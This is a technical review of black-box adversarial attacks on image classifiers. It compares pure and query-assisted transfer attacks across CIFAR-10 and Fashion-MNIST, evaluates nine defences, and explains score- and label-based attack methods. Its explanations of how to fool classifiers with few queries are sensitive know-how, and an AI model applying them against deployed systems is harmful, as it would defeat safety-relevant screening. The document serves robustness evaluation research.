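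| C&W | 7.7% | 1.4% | 8.6% | 3.9% |
| EAD | 8.1% | 1.3% | 9.5% | 6.1% |

The queries raise the success rate of each of the first four methods by 7 to 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 19 to 26 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, pure MIM failed on 384 of 1,000 pictures and mixed MIM on 259, about a third fewer. On Fashion-MNIST, the failures fell by more than two thirds, from 351 to 111.

It is hard to say why Fashion-MNIST benefits so much more. One possible reason is its looser limit on changes, which puts the nearest synthetic pictures inside the region where the attack takes place. But the target's architecture and the difficulty of the task also differ. Running the CIFAR-10 attack with a smaller augmentation step would be an easy way to test the first explanation.

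Targeted attacks, in which the attacker must produce one randomly chosen wrong label, also improve. MIM's success rate rose from 14.7% to 22.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.3% to 54.0% on Fashion-MNIST. A pure attacker's model may roughly match the target on where the "coat" region ends, but not on whether the "shirt" or "dress" region begins there. Liu and colleagues had found that networks differ a good deal on this point, and the target's labels for synthetic pictures supply some of the missing information.

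### The methods that get weaker

The 2019 paper's own results for C&W and EAD contradict its claim that the pure attack is never stronger than the mixed one. Untargeted C&W succeeded on 8% of CIFAR-10 pictures in the pure setting and 2% in the mixed one. On Fashion-MNIST, it succeeded on 9% in the pure setting and 5% in the mixed one. The later runs gave nearly the same result, and their drop on CIFAR-10 from 7.7% to 1.4% is far too large to be due to chance in which pictures were tested.

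C&W and EAD look for the smallest change that fools the synthetic model, while the other methods can make changes as large as the limit allows. This probably explains why C&W and EAD transfer so badly in both settings, and may also explain why they do worse when the synthetic model is better.

Suppose the target's boundary is 0.030 from a picture in the direction of the attack. The pure attacker's model has its boundary at 0.040 and the mixed attacker's model has it at 0.028, so the mixed model is a much better copy of the target. But C&W stops just past 0.028 on the mixed model and fails, while on the pure model it goes to 0.040 and succeeds. An attack that always went to 0.050 would succeed with either model.

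The example is invented, and neither study measured these distances, but the low success rates fit it. C&W picks the direction in which the synthetic model's boundary is unusually close, so the target's boundary will usually be further away. C&W also has a setting, $\kappa$, that makes it continue until the synthetic model is confident in the wrong label. The published attack settings don't give a value for $\kappa$, but a larger one would presumably have helped both attackers.

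This exception matters little to an attacker, because C&W and EAD were the worst choices. MIM was the best of the six methods in both settings and on both datasets, and it improved in the mixed attack. The exception matters more to someone testing a classifier, because a tester who used only C&W would conclude that queries make the attacker weaker.

### When the mixed attacker has less data

Mahmood and colleagues also gave the mixed attacker smaller shares of the training set. The table shows untargeted success rates for MIM and FGSM. The first row is for the pure attacker, who still has all the data.

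| Attacker | CIFAR-10, MIM | CIFAR-10, FGSM | Fashion-MNIST, MIM | Fashion-MNIST, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure, 100% | 61.6% | 55.7% | 64.9% | 57.1% |
| Mixed, 1% | 20.7% | 24.9% | 52.5% | 71.0% |
| Mixed, 25% | 40.3% | 44.9% | 86.5% | 89.2% |
| Mixed, 50% | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.3% | 86.8% |
| Mixed, 75% | 60.8% | 57.5% | 88.6% | 80.5% |
| Mixed, 100% | 74.1% | 66.6% | 88.9% | 76.6% |

On CIFAR-10, a mixed attacker using MIM needs about three quarters of the training set to match a pure attacker who has all of it. With a quarter of the data (12,500 images), the mixed attack is 21 points behind. On Fashion-MNIST, it is 22 points ahead with a quarter of the data, and it overtakes the pure attack at some point between 1% and 25% (600 to 15,000 images).

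The risk to a service that keeps most of its training pictures private but answers queries freely depends heavily on the task. If the service is like the CIFAR-10 classifier, an attacker who can query it is no more dangerous than one who stole the training set and never sent a query. For a service like the clothing classifier, keeping the data private helps little unless nearly all of it stays private.

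The crossing points also depend on the method and the goal. In the targeted version on CIFAR-10, mixed MIM with half the data reached 17.4%, slightly above the pure attacker's 14.7%. In the untargeted version on Fashion-MNIST, mixed FGSM with 1% of the data reached 71.0%, which beats every pure attack in the study, so 600 pictures with some queries apparently helped the attacker more than 60,000 pictures without queries. This result needs to be repeated, because the lead over the best pure attack is 6 points and FGSM's results on this dataset differed by about as much between the two papers.

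*Beware the Black-Box* uses MIM for its main comparison of data shares on the grounds that it was the best method against the undefended networks. That is true for an attacker with the full training set, but with 1% or 25% of the data, FGSM did better on both datasets. The MIM columns therefore understate what an attacker with less data can do.

On CIFAR-10, the MIM result rises by 3.4 points when the attacker goes from half the data to three quarters, and by 13.3 points with the last quarter. This is odd, because one would expect each further batch of pictures to help less than the one before. The full-data result is probably sound, since the 2019 run gave 72%, so the attacker with three quarters of the data may have ended up with a poor synthetic model by chance. If so, the true crossing point on CIFAR-10 is somewhat below three quarters of the data.

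On Fashion-MNIST, FGSM even weakens as the attacker gets more data, from 89.2% with a quarter of the training set to 76.6% with all of it. The 2019 run gave 83% with all the data, so part of the drop may be chance, but both full-data results are below 89.2%. BIM, PGD and MIM show no such decline. The scores of a model trained on 480,000 pictures may curve more sharply as the input changes than those of a model trained on 120,000, which would mislead FGSM's single large step but have little effect on the other three attacks. Measuring how often FGSM fooled the synthetic model itself would help test this explanation, but the results cover only the target.

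C&W's success rate also falls steadily on Fashion-MNIST, from 9.0% with 1% of the data to 3.9% with all of it. This fits the idea that a closer copy of the classifier can hurt an attack that stops at the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10 the rate stays between 0.5% and 1.4%, which is too low to draw a conclusion from.

If every attacker runs four rounds, an attacker with less data also makes fewer queries, so the rising success rates reflect both more data and more queries. An attacker with 500 pictures could run more rounds and ask for many more labels, but the table doesn't show how much that would help.

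### The missing comparisons

The 2019 paper calls the mixed attack more powerful than both the pure and the oracle-based attack, and cites its experiments as confirmation. But the tables it cites contain only pure and mixed attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* has no oracle-based attacker either, so neither study directly compares the mixed attack with the oracle-based one.

The mixed attacker with 1% of the data is the closest stand-in for an oracle-based attacker. It is too strong in one respect, because it has more real pictures than Papernot's attacker, but too weak in another, because on CIFAR-10 it makes fewer than half as many queries as one of Papernot's attacks on MetaMind. Taken at face value, its results suggest that the full mixed attack is much better than an oracle-based one on CIFAR-10 (74.1% against 24.9%, using the best method for each) and moderately better on Fashion-MNIST (88.9%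 against 71.0%).

*Besting the Black-Box* (Mahmood et al.) reports that the mixed attack improved on Papernot's original by more than 30% on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The two attacks used different data and different white-box methods, but results for the attacker with 1% of the data show roughly how much each difference contributed. On CIFAR-10, increasing the data from 1% to 100% while keeping FGSM adds 42 points, and switching to MIM adds another 7 or 8. On Fashion-MNIST, the extra data adds only about 6 points with FGSM, and switching to MIM adds 12.

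This division also depends on which change comes first. An attacker with 1% of the data who switched from FGSM to MIM before getting more data would have done worse on both datasets. More data and a better method seem to help each other, but measuring by how much would require an experiment that varies each separately, starting from Papernot's own seeds.

The mixed attacker's synthetic model trains on more pictures than the pure attacker's (400,000 against 50,000 for CIFAR-10), so the mixed attacker's advantage could come from the extra pictures rather than from the target's labels.

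The results for attackers with less data are some evidence against this. With a quarter of CIFAR-10, the mixed attacker has 100,000 pictures, twice as many as the pure attacker, and still does far worse. With half, it has four times as many and does slightly worse. Extra pictures clearly don't make up for missing real photographs. They could still help an attacker who already has all the real photographs, which is the case where the mixed attack won.

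In a direct test, the pure attacker would generate synthetic pictures with the same augmentation method and give each one the true label of the photograph it came from. Both synthetic models would then train equally long on the same number of pictures. If the mixed attack kept its 12-point lead, the target's answers would be the cause.

The pure attacker could also have used data augmentation, such as mirroring pictures or shifting them by a few pixels, which requires no queries and is common when training on CIFAR-10. Mahmood and colleagues used their software's built-in augmentation to train the ResNet56 target but switched it off for the synthetic models. The mixed attacker had 350,000 synthetic pictures to make up for this, while the pure attacker had no extra pictures. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from leaving out an easy improvement to the pure attack.

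### Other networks, and larger pictures

The choice of synthetic model may matter more than any of this. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, trained eight networks for CIFAR-10 and measured how often adversarial examples made on one network fooled another. They used no label queries, so each pair amounts to a pure attack. For each pair they reported the most successful of FGSM, PGD and MIM, with changes of at most 0.031, and counted only pictures that both networks classified correctly.

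Examples made on a ResNet-164 fooled a ResNet-56 83.6% of the time, and examples made on a separately trained copy of the ResNet-56 fooled it 85.9% of the time. The full mixed attack fooled a ResNet-56 74.1% of the time, even though the mixed attacker could make larger changes, of up to 0.05. A pure attacker who guesses the right family of networks can therefore do better than a mixed attacker who uses a small network with four convolutional layers.

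This doesn't contradict the inclusion argument, since the mixed attacker could also train a ResNet-164. But it narrows the earlier result, in which the target's labels added 12 points for a synthetic model that was rather unlike the target. The labels may add less when the pure attack already succeeds 84% of the time, because fewer failures are left to correct.

A bad guess is very costly. Three of the eight networks were vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and relate the patches to one another, and a fourth combined a transformer with a ResNet. Against ViT-L-16, a transformer with 24 layers, the pure attack worked as follows:

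| Synthetic model | Type | Success against ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | Convolutional | 5.3% |
| BiT-M-R50 | Convolutional, with extra pre-training | 5.7% |
| ViT-B-32 | Transformer, 12 layers | 75.5% |
| ViT-B-16 | Transformer, 12 layers | 88.9% |

Shared pre-training does not seem to explain why adversarial examples made with one transformer fool the others. The transformers were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger image collection than CIFAR-10. BiT-M-R50, a convolutional network, had the same kind of pre-training, but its examples did no better than those of the plain ResNet-56.

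The pattern also holds for ImageNet's larger images, where the researchers allowed changes of 0.062. Examples made on a ResNet-50 fooled a ResNet-152 in 86.7% of cases but a ViT-L-16 in only 18.8%. Wang and colleagues found a similar divide in their 2026 benchmark.

Mahmood and colleagues ran the full mixed attack in this study too, with ViT-B-32 as the synthetic model, mainly to test a defence that combines a transformer with a convolutional network. They report that the defence kept an accuracy of 57%, 26.2 points higher than a single model's. The single model's accuracy was therefore about 31%, which means the attack succeeded against it about 69% of the time.

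If the single model was ViT-L-16, the mixed attack did no better than the 75.5% that ViT-B-32 achieved without queries. This is weak evidence that queries failed to help, because the two figures come from different experiments and the 75.5% is the best of three methods. The comparison also gives little support for the 12-point gain on the ResNet56. A pure attack run under the same conditions as the mixed one would have settled the question for transformers.

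Such evidence is scarce partly because training with the full dataset takes so much computation, which is why the researchers reported results for the mixed attack only on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training pictures in its usual version, four rounds would require more than 10 million pictures and as many queries.

Queries could be much more useful for choosing the synthetic model than for labelling its training data. If a mixed attacker tested 50 adversarial examples from ResNet-56 and 50 from ViT-B-32 on ViT-L-16, about 3 of the ResNet-56 examples and 38 of the ViT-B-32 examples would succeed. The attacker would need only 100 queries to find this difference of 70 percentage points in success rate.

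## Is it still stronger when the classifier is defended?

Whether the mixed attack is still stronger than the pure one depends on the defence. In the main study, the target's labels helped the attacker more against some defended classifiers than against an undefended one, but much less against others. The mixed attack did slightly worse than the pure one against the defence that withstood both attacks best.

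### Nine defences

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood and colleagues ran both attacks on nine defences:

- Buffer zones (BUZz) returns the null label unless all of its networks agree. BUZz-8 has eight networks.
- The Odds are Odd (Odds) adds random noise to many copies of the picture and returns the null label if the class scores shift in a suspicious way.
- Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies randomly chosen changes, such as swirling, zooming or added noise, in a random order. BaRT-7 uses seven.
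- Ensemble diversity (ADP) averages three networks, which it trains to disagree about the wrong classes.
- Error-correcting output codes (ECOC) gives each class a codeword, has four small networks predict the bits, and picks the class with the nearest codeword.
- k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the scores jump about and ruins the gradient.
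- Feature distillation compresses the picture much as JPEG does, but rounds most coarsely the details that matter least to a neural network.
- ComDefend compresses the picture with one network, adds noise and rebuilds it with another.
- The distribution classifier resizes and pads the picture at random many times, then bases the label on the spread of the resulting scores.

The attackers and their settings were the same as for the undefended classifiers. The rates below are untargeted success rates for MIM, and the mixed attacker has the full training set. The study reports each defence's score as a difference from the undefended network's score, so each rate below is 100% minus the sum of that difference and the undefended score.

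| Target | CIFAR-10, pure | CIFAR-10, mixed | Change | Fashion-MNIST, pure | Fashion-MNIST, mixed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 61.6% | 74.1% | +12.5 | 64.9% | 88.9% | +24.0 |
| k-WTA | 61.5% | 86.5% | +25.0 | 63.7% | 93.7% | +30.0 |
| ADP | 61.5% | 85.3% | +23.8 | 67.9% | 89.6% | +21.7 |
| ECOC | 61.9% | 77.1% | +15.2 | 56.4% | 81.5% | +25.1 |
| Distribution classifier | 60.0% | 75.1% | +15.1 | 62.3% | 90.0% | +27.7 |
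| Odds | 38.3% | 42.2% | +3.9 | 63.4% | 86.5% | +23.1 |
| ComDefend | 63.6% | 65.7% | +2.1 | 58.9% | 81.5% | +22.6 |
| BaRT-4 | 55.5% | 55.7% | +0.2 | 50.0% | 61.6% | +11.6 |
| Feature distillation | 60.6% | 60.3% | −0.3 | 63.8% | 93.2% | +29.4 |
| BaRT-7 | 62.5% | 57.4% | −5.1 | Not tested | Not tested | |
| BUZz-2 | 30.1% | 24.8% | −5.3 | 20.2% | 26.9% | +6.7 |
| BUZz-8 | 10.8% | 7.4% | −3.4 | 9.7% | 8.0% | −1.7 |

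On Fashion-MNIST, only BUZz-8 is more robust to the mixed attack than to the pure one. On CIFAR-10, which attack is stronger varies much more from defense to defense, and several of the differences between the two attacks are small enough to need a closer look.

The large gains on k-WTA and ADP are surprising, because the mixed attack fooled these two defended classifiers more often than it fooled an undefended one. A pure attack would not have revealed this, since its success rates against them are almost the same as against the undefended one. k-WTA's designers had claimed that it resists attacks through a synthetic model better than an ordinary network does. That always seemed unlikely, because the synthetic model has ordinary gradients whatever the defence does to the target's gradients. Mahmood and colleagues say they cannot adequately explain the result on ADP, which is slightly more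 accurate than the undefended network on clean pictures.

With only half the training data, the mixed attack already succeeded 81.5% of the time against k-WTA and 77.3% against ADP, so one lucky synthetic model can't be the reason. The undefended ResNet56 may have been unusually hard to copy, but we can't tell because the study trained only one. Training five undefended networks from different random starts and attacking each would show how much the baseline varies.

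### Was the pure attack ever supposed to win?

The BUZz results in the 2019 paper by Mahmood and colleagues also contradict its claim that the pure attack is never stronger than the mixed one. These are the success rates for untargeted MIM:

| Target | CIFAR-10, pure | CIFAR-10, mixed | Fashion-MNIST, pure | Fashion-MNIST, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 62% | 72% | 65% | 90% |
| BUZz-2 | 30% | 32% | 22% | 29% |
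| BUZz-4 | 16% | 14% | 15% | 18% |
| BUZz-8 | 10% | 7% | 10% | 8% |

The mixed attack's advantage over the pure attack shrinks as the defender adds networks, and with eight networks the mixed attack is slightly weaker on both datasets. For BUZz-8 on CIFAR-10, the paper reports a defence accuracy of 0.90 against the pure attack and 0.93 against the mixed one.

A gap of three points on 1,000 pictures could be chance. With the later study's figures for BUZz-8, 10.8% and 7.4%, the standard error of the difference is

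$$\sqrt{\frac{0.108 \cdot 0.892}{1000} + \frac{0.074 \cdot 0.926}{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

so the gap is about 2.6 standard errors. That would be fairly convincing for a single comparison planned in advance. It is less so for one picked out of a long table, and the formula ignores the randomness in training the synthetic model.

Small gaps between attacks can be unreliable. Against BUZz-2 on CIFAR-10, the mixed attack was 2 points ahead in the 2019 paper and 5 points behind in the later study, and its success rate fell from 32% to 24.8%. This drop is hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper's report that five runs, each with newly drawn secret transformations, differed by only about 1%. Those runs probably used mostly the same test pictures, so they would not reveal sampling error, but sampling error alone hardly accounts for 7 points.

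The result for BUZz-8 is more consistent. The pure attack did better in both papers and on both datasets, by 2 to 3 points each time. For CIFAR-10, the 2019 paper reports the most successful of the five mixed runs, which should have favoured the mixed attack. FGSM, BIM and PGD also did slightly worse in the mixed setting in the later study, but they used the same synthetic models as MIM, so they are weaker evidence than three independent tests would be. The reversal is probably real but small, and both attacks fail at least 89% of the time.

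None of this refutes the argument from inclusion, since a mixed attacker facing BUZz-8 could simply switch to the pure attack.

### Mistakes that the attacker didn't cause

The pure column for CIFAR-10 has another problem. The published procedure is to count only pictures that the target labels correctly before the attack, but the C&W results suggest that the pure runs did not follow it.

C&W's examples rarely transfer, so a target's defence accuracy against it should be close to 100%. In the mixed runs it usually is. In the pure runs it stays close to the target's ordinary accuracy on clean pictures:

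| CIFAR-10 target | Accuracy without an attack | Defence accuracy, pure C&W | Defence accuracy, mixed C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.8% | 92.3% | 98.6% |
| ComDefend | 88.5% | 86.9% | 96.7% |
| Distribution classifier | 83.2% | 81.9% | 96.1% |
| Feature distillation | 71.3% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| BaRT-7 | 61.1% | 58.6% | 70.4% |

The simplest explanation is that the pure runs included pictures the target would have got wrong anyway and credited them to the attacker. If a share $e$ of the pictures was wrong from the start and stayed wrong, the measured rate $r$ corresponds to a true success rate of

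$$\alpha = \frac{r - e}{1 - e}$$

For feature distillation, $e$ is 28.7% and $r$ is 60.6%, which gives about 45%. The mixed attack, at 60.3%, would then lead by about 15 points instead of tying. On the undefended network, the pure rate would drop from 61.6% to about 59%, and most of C&W's apparent decline in the mixed setting would be due to how successes are counted rather than to the closer imitation.

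BaRT's figures are harder to correct because it draws new transformations each time, so it can classify the same picture correctly once and wrongly the next time without any attack. This is presumably why C&W was counted as succeeding against BaRT-7 nearly 30% of the time even in the mixed runs. Up to half of the mixed attack's 57.4% success rate with MIM may be BaRT's own mistakes, and the pure attack's 62.5% probably includes even more of them. The mixed attack's 5-point lower success rate on BaRT-7 is therefore not evidence that queries hurt the attacker.

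The same correction can't put the mixed attack ahead on BUZz-8. When BUZz-8 fails on a clean picture, it nearly always returns the null label, which counts against the attacker. Including such pictures would make the pure attack look weaker than it is, so leaving them out should widen its lead over the mixed attack.

### Why do some defences blunt the mixed attack?

Mahmood and colleagues point to the null label, which costs the attacker a training picture each time the target returns it.

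The losses also compound. Augmentation moves a picture according to the label that the target returned, so a refused picture can't produce offspring in the next round. If the target accepts all $n$ original pictures but only a share $s$ of the synthetic ones, the final training set contains

$$n(1 + s)^3$$

pictures instead of $8n$. Suppose BUZz refuses half of the synthetic pictures. The attacker on CIFAR-10 ends up with about 169,000 pictures instead of 400,000, and the missing ones are not a random selection. BUZz refuses a picture when its networks disagree, which tends to happen near the boundaries between classes, and those are the regions the synthetic pictures were supposed to explore.

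The results for Odds fit this account. Its test for suspicious pictures works to some extent on CIFAR-10, where the mixed attack gained only 3.9 points. The test barely works on Fashion-MNIST, where the gain was 23.1 points, about the same as with no defence.

The 2019 paper also tests the null label on its own, without secret transformations or a vote, using an ordinary network that returns it whenever the top score falls below a cutoff. On CIFAR-10, the mixed attack with MIM succeeded 72% of the time without a cutoff, 48% with a cutoff of 0.7, 23% with 0.95 and 11% with 0.99. The cutoff was much less effective on Fashion-MNIST, where the best attack still succeeded half the time at 0.99.

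Null labels deprive the attacker of training data, but the target can also return one for the finished adversarial example, which makes the attack fail. The published figures don't separate these two effects. A researcher could separate them by having the target answer every training query with an ordinary class and return null labels only for the finished adversarial examples. If the mixed attack then overtook the pure one on BUZz-8, the lost training data would explain why it had been weaker.

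Random answers are another plausible cause. BaRT may label the same picture "frog" once and "bird" the next time, and a synthetic model trained on such labels learns some of the noise. On CIFAR-10, the mixed attack gained 7.5 points against BaRT with one transformation, gained almost nothing with four, and lost points with seven and ten. This looks like the pattern noisy labels would produce, but the counting problem also gets worse as BaRT adds transformations and loses accuracy, so it alone may explain much of the trend. An attacker could reduce the noise by submitting each picture several times and keeping the most common answer, though nine submissions per picture would raise the total from 400,000 queries to 3.6 million.

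One might also suspect that a single small network can't imitate a group of networks that vote. The results for ADP and ECOC speak against this as a general explanation. Both combine several networks, and the mixed attack gained more against them on CIFAR-10 than against an undefended network. What sets BUZz apart is that its networks must be unanimous and that each sees a differently transformed picture. The transformation also changes the attacker's perturbation. If network $j$ first applies a linear map $A_j x + b_j$ and then resizes the result with an operation $i_j$, a perturbation $\eta$ reaches it as

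$$i_j(A_j \eta)$$

Random maps reduce accuracy too much on CIFAR-10, so $A_j$ leaves the picture unchanged there and only the resizing alters the perturbation. The secret offset $b_j$ still makes each network learn from different pictures. To succeed, the attacker needs one perturbation that pushes all eight networks to the same wrong label. A model of the combined answer gives little guidance on how to do that if its training data leaves out the cases in which the networks disagree.

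### How much do the defences help?

Mahmood and colleagues measure a defence by how much it improves defence accuracy over the undefended network under the same attack. They regard anything below 25 percentage points as marginal. Against the full mixed attack, only two of the nine defences reached that mark on each dataset: BUZz and Odds on CIFAR-10, and BUZz and BaRT on Fashion-MNIST. For untargeted MIM on CIFAR-10, BUZz-8 improved defence accuracy by 66.7 points and Odds by 31.9.

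This measure depends on how well the undefended network does, which changes with the attack. Feature distillation appears to improve from 1 point in the pure setting to 13.8 in the mixed one, but only because the undefended network does worse in the mixed setting. According to the same tables, the attacks fooled feature distillation equally often in both.

Every defence that cleared the 25-point mark also made the classifier less accurate on clean pictures:

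| Defence | Dataset | Improvement under mixed MIM | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUZz-8 | CIFAR-10 | 66.7 points | 17.1 points |
| BUZz-8 | Fashion-MNIST | 80.9 points | 15.8 points |
| BUZz-2 | CIFAR-10 | 49.3 points | 7.7 points |
| Odds | CIFAR-10 | 31.9 points | 21.4 points |
| BaRT-6 | Fashion-MNIST | 30.6 points | 15.4 points |

The 2019 paper combines the two columns. If an undefended classifier has accuracy $p$, the defence lowers it by $\gamma$, and the attack success rate is $\alpha$, then the accuracy under attack is

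$$(p - \gamma)(1 - \alpha)$$

For BUZz-8 on CIFAR-10, this is $0.757 \times 0.926$, or about 70%. For the undefended network, it is $0.928 \times 0.259$, or 24%. Odds reaches only 41% because it misclassifies or rejects so many clean pictures.

Someone deciding whether to install BUZz-8 also needs to know how often attacks occur. BUZz-8 lowers accuracy by 17 points on ordinary pictures and raises it by 46 on attacked ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 27% of pictures are adversarial. Few services face attacks nearly that often. But this calculation treats all failures as equally bad, and a successful attack may do far more harm than a refused picture. For a classifier that screens for weapons at an airport, BUZz-8 could be worthwhile even if attacks were very rare.

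### What stronger attacks did to the same defences

A low success rate for the mixed attack doesn't prove that a defence is sound. White-box attackers have since shown that some of these defences are much weaker than their designers believed, but their attacks require the target's parameters.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, including four of the nine here. Against k-WTA, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the picture, which smoothed out the jumps and cut the classifier's accuracy to 0%. Against Odds, they gave the adversarial picture the same scores as an ordinary picture of another class. The statistical test then detected none of the attacks, though its designers had claimed it detected 71.4%. ECOC's accuracy fell from a reported 57% to below 5% once they removed some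 calculations that made its gradient numerically unstable. They also circumvented ADP, whose designers had stopped several of their test attacks after only ten steps.

The same paper notes that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so they can't usually disprove a claim that a defence keeps less than about 50% accuracy. The mixed attack succeeded 77% to 87% of the time against k-WTA, ADP and ECOC on CIFAR-10. It had an advantage because it could change each pixel value by up to 0.05, while the white-box attacks on k-WTA, Odds and ECOC were limited to 0.031. Even so, it would have shown that k-WTA, ADP and ECOC were ineffective at the 0.05 bound, without the attacker knowing how they worked.

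BaRT has held up somewhat better. Its designers tested it with an attack that used small trained networks in place of the transformations whose gradients are hard to compute. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that these networks were poor substitutes. Each could only relate pixels fewer than 11 positions apart, so it could not reproduce a crop that moves pixels much further. On Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, their version of BaRT kept 52.3% accuracy against this kind of attack and 25.2% when they used exact gradients wherever possible. They then tuned their own random-transformation defence as carefully as they could. An improved attack reduced its accuracy to 6.3% on Imagenette, but only to 29.9% on CIFAR-10, where it was 81.1% without an attack.

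*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) still lists BaRT among the few defences that show some robustness to tailored attacks, citing a figure of 29% on CIFAR-10. That would be a modest result, and it suggests that randomness hinders both white-box and black-box attackers.

### Newer defences, mostly different attackers

Recent evaluations of defended classifiers rarely give the attacker both training data and label queries for building a synthetic model. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) focuses on attackers who only query the target, arguing that a synthetic model needs data very similar to the target's own. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) also tests a query attack, against adversarially trained networks and Blacklight, a defence that looks for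 suspiciously similar queries. Djilani and colleagues come closer to the mixed setting. Their 13 attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet50 include "hybrid" ones that combine synthetic models with queries, but these use queries to improve individual adversarial examples, not to label training data.

Adversarial training is the most important gap in the evidence. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) describes the best current defences as based on it, and combines it with a redesigned version of ECOC. Mahmood and colleagues left it out of their nine defences because a defender can add it to almost any of them, which would make it unclear which part had helped. Their 2019 paper did run the mixed attack on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 86% clean accuracy. The best method, PGD, succeeded 55% of the time, but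 the paper gives no pure result for the same network. The target's labels might help a good deal, since adversarial training changes the boundaries in a way that the original labels don't reveal. But a pure attacker who guessed the defence could also train the synthetic model adversarially, and might get much of the same benefit without any queries.

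## Can other black-box attacks do better than the mixed attack?

Other black-box attacks can do better than the mixed attack, at least against undefended classifiers. Attacks that query the classifier separately for each picture have fooled it on nearly every picture in published tests, and some need no more access than the mixed attacker has.

This doesn't contradict *Beware the Black-Box*, where Mahmood and colleagues call the mixed attack the strongest of the "model" attacks, which build a synthetic model. In all three settings they compare, the attacker uses queries, if at all, mainly to train that model. In their 2019 paper, they also write of "the strongest black-box adversary" without limiting the claim to model attacks, although they had excluded two other families of attack.

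### Estimating the gradient from scores

Score-based attacks need a target that returns its confidence scores. The attacker changes one pixel value slightly in each direction and sees how the score for the true label $y$ responds. If $e_i$ is a step along pixel value $i$ and $\delta$ is a small number, the slope is roughly

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f_y(x + \delta e_i) - f_y(x - \delta e_i)}{2\delta}$$

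Suppose raising a pixel value by 0.01 gives a cat score of 0.702, and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.698. The slope is 0.004/0.02, or 0.2, so the attacker can reduce the score by lowering that pixel value. With the slope for every pixel, they can run a white-box attack on the target itself.

The trouble is the cost. Each slope takes two queries, so one gradient for a CIFAR-10 picture takes 6,144, and the attack needs a new gradient at every step. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, put the average for ZOO, the first attack of this kind, at over two million queries per ImageNet picture. Later methods change all the pixel values at once along a random direction $u_j$ and average over $N$ directions:

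$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{f_y(x + \delta u_j) - f_y(x)}{\delta}\, u_j$$

This takes $N + 1$ queries, while AutoZOOM uses only two per step. Its estimate is much rougher, but an attacker can take many more steps with the same number of queries.

Square Attack adds randomly placed coloured squares to the picture and keeps each one that brings the scores closer to a mistake, without estimating a gradient. In the results Mahmood and Rathbun collected, it fooled a ResNet-50 on every ImageNet picture within a bound of 0.05, using an average of 73 queries.

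### Searching the boundary with labels alone

Decision-based attacks need only the hard label, which the mixed attacker also has. The attacker starts with a picture that the target already misclassifies, however different it looks from the original, and brings it closer to the original.

Take a cat picture $x$ and a starting picture $x'$ that the target labels "dog". One step of the Boundary Attack, an early example, goes like this:

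1. Move $x'$ a little in a random direction, keeping its distance from $x$ about the same.
2. Move it a little towards $x$.
3. Submit the result to the target. If the label is still wrong, keep the new picture. If it is "cat", go back and try another direction.

The picture moves randomly along the edge of the cat region and gradually approaches $x$, but most of the random directions are wasted. HopSkipJump, a later attack, first finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between a picture labeled "cat" and one labeled "dog". It then submits many small variations of that point and uses their labels to estimate roughly which way the boundary faces.

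Ray-search attacks treat the problem as a choice of direction. For a direction $\theta$, let $r(\theta)$ be the distance from $x$ to the first wrong label:

$$r(\theta) = \inf\Big\{\lambda > 0 : F\Big(x + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Big) \neq y\Big\}$$

The attacker wants the direction with the smallest $r$. Unlike the label, $r$ changes gradually as $\theta$ changes, so the attacker can reduce it in small steps. Measuring $r$ exactly takes a series of queries, but *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortcut from an earlier attack, Sign-OPT, that uses one query to find whether $r$ grows or shrinks, though not by how much. The attacker tilts the direction slightly, goes the same distance as before and submits the resulting picture. If the target still labels it "cat", the boundary is further away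 in the new direction. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer.

### Were there good reasons to leave these attacks out?

Mahmood and colleagues had a sound reason to exclude score-based attacks, because their target returns only labels. When a target returns scores, the mixed attack is a poor choice for an attacker who only wants to fool it on a few hundred pictures.

Mahmood and colleagues give weaker reasons for leaving out decision-based attacks. In the 2019 paper, they say that these attacks perform worse than the pure attack because they take so many queries and so much computation. But their own mixed attacker has unlimited queries, and uses 400,000 of them in four rounds of augmentation on CIFAR-10.

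Later results don't support the claim about performance either. RayS, a ray-search attack from 2020, needs only labels. Mahmood and Rathbun list its success rate as 98.9% on ImageNet against Inception v3, using an average of 748 queries per picture. On CIFAR-10 they list 99.8% for RayS and 74% for the mixed attack. They conclude that transfer attacks in general succeed less often than the best attacks that query the target directly. Kaleel Mahmood and co-author Marten van Dijk had also helped design the mixed attack.

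This seems to conflict with the 20% that Suya and colleagues' survey gives for the best hard-label attack within 10,000 queries. But that figure appears in a discussion of targeted attacks, which must produce a specific label, while RayS can produce any wrong label.

The number of pictures determines which attack uses fewer queries. If RayS needed 748 queries per picture on CIFAR-10 too, it would reach the mixed attack's 400,000 after about 535 pictures. Beyond that, the mixed attack would use fewer queries, since it needs only one for each further picture.

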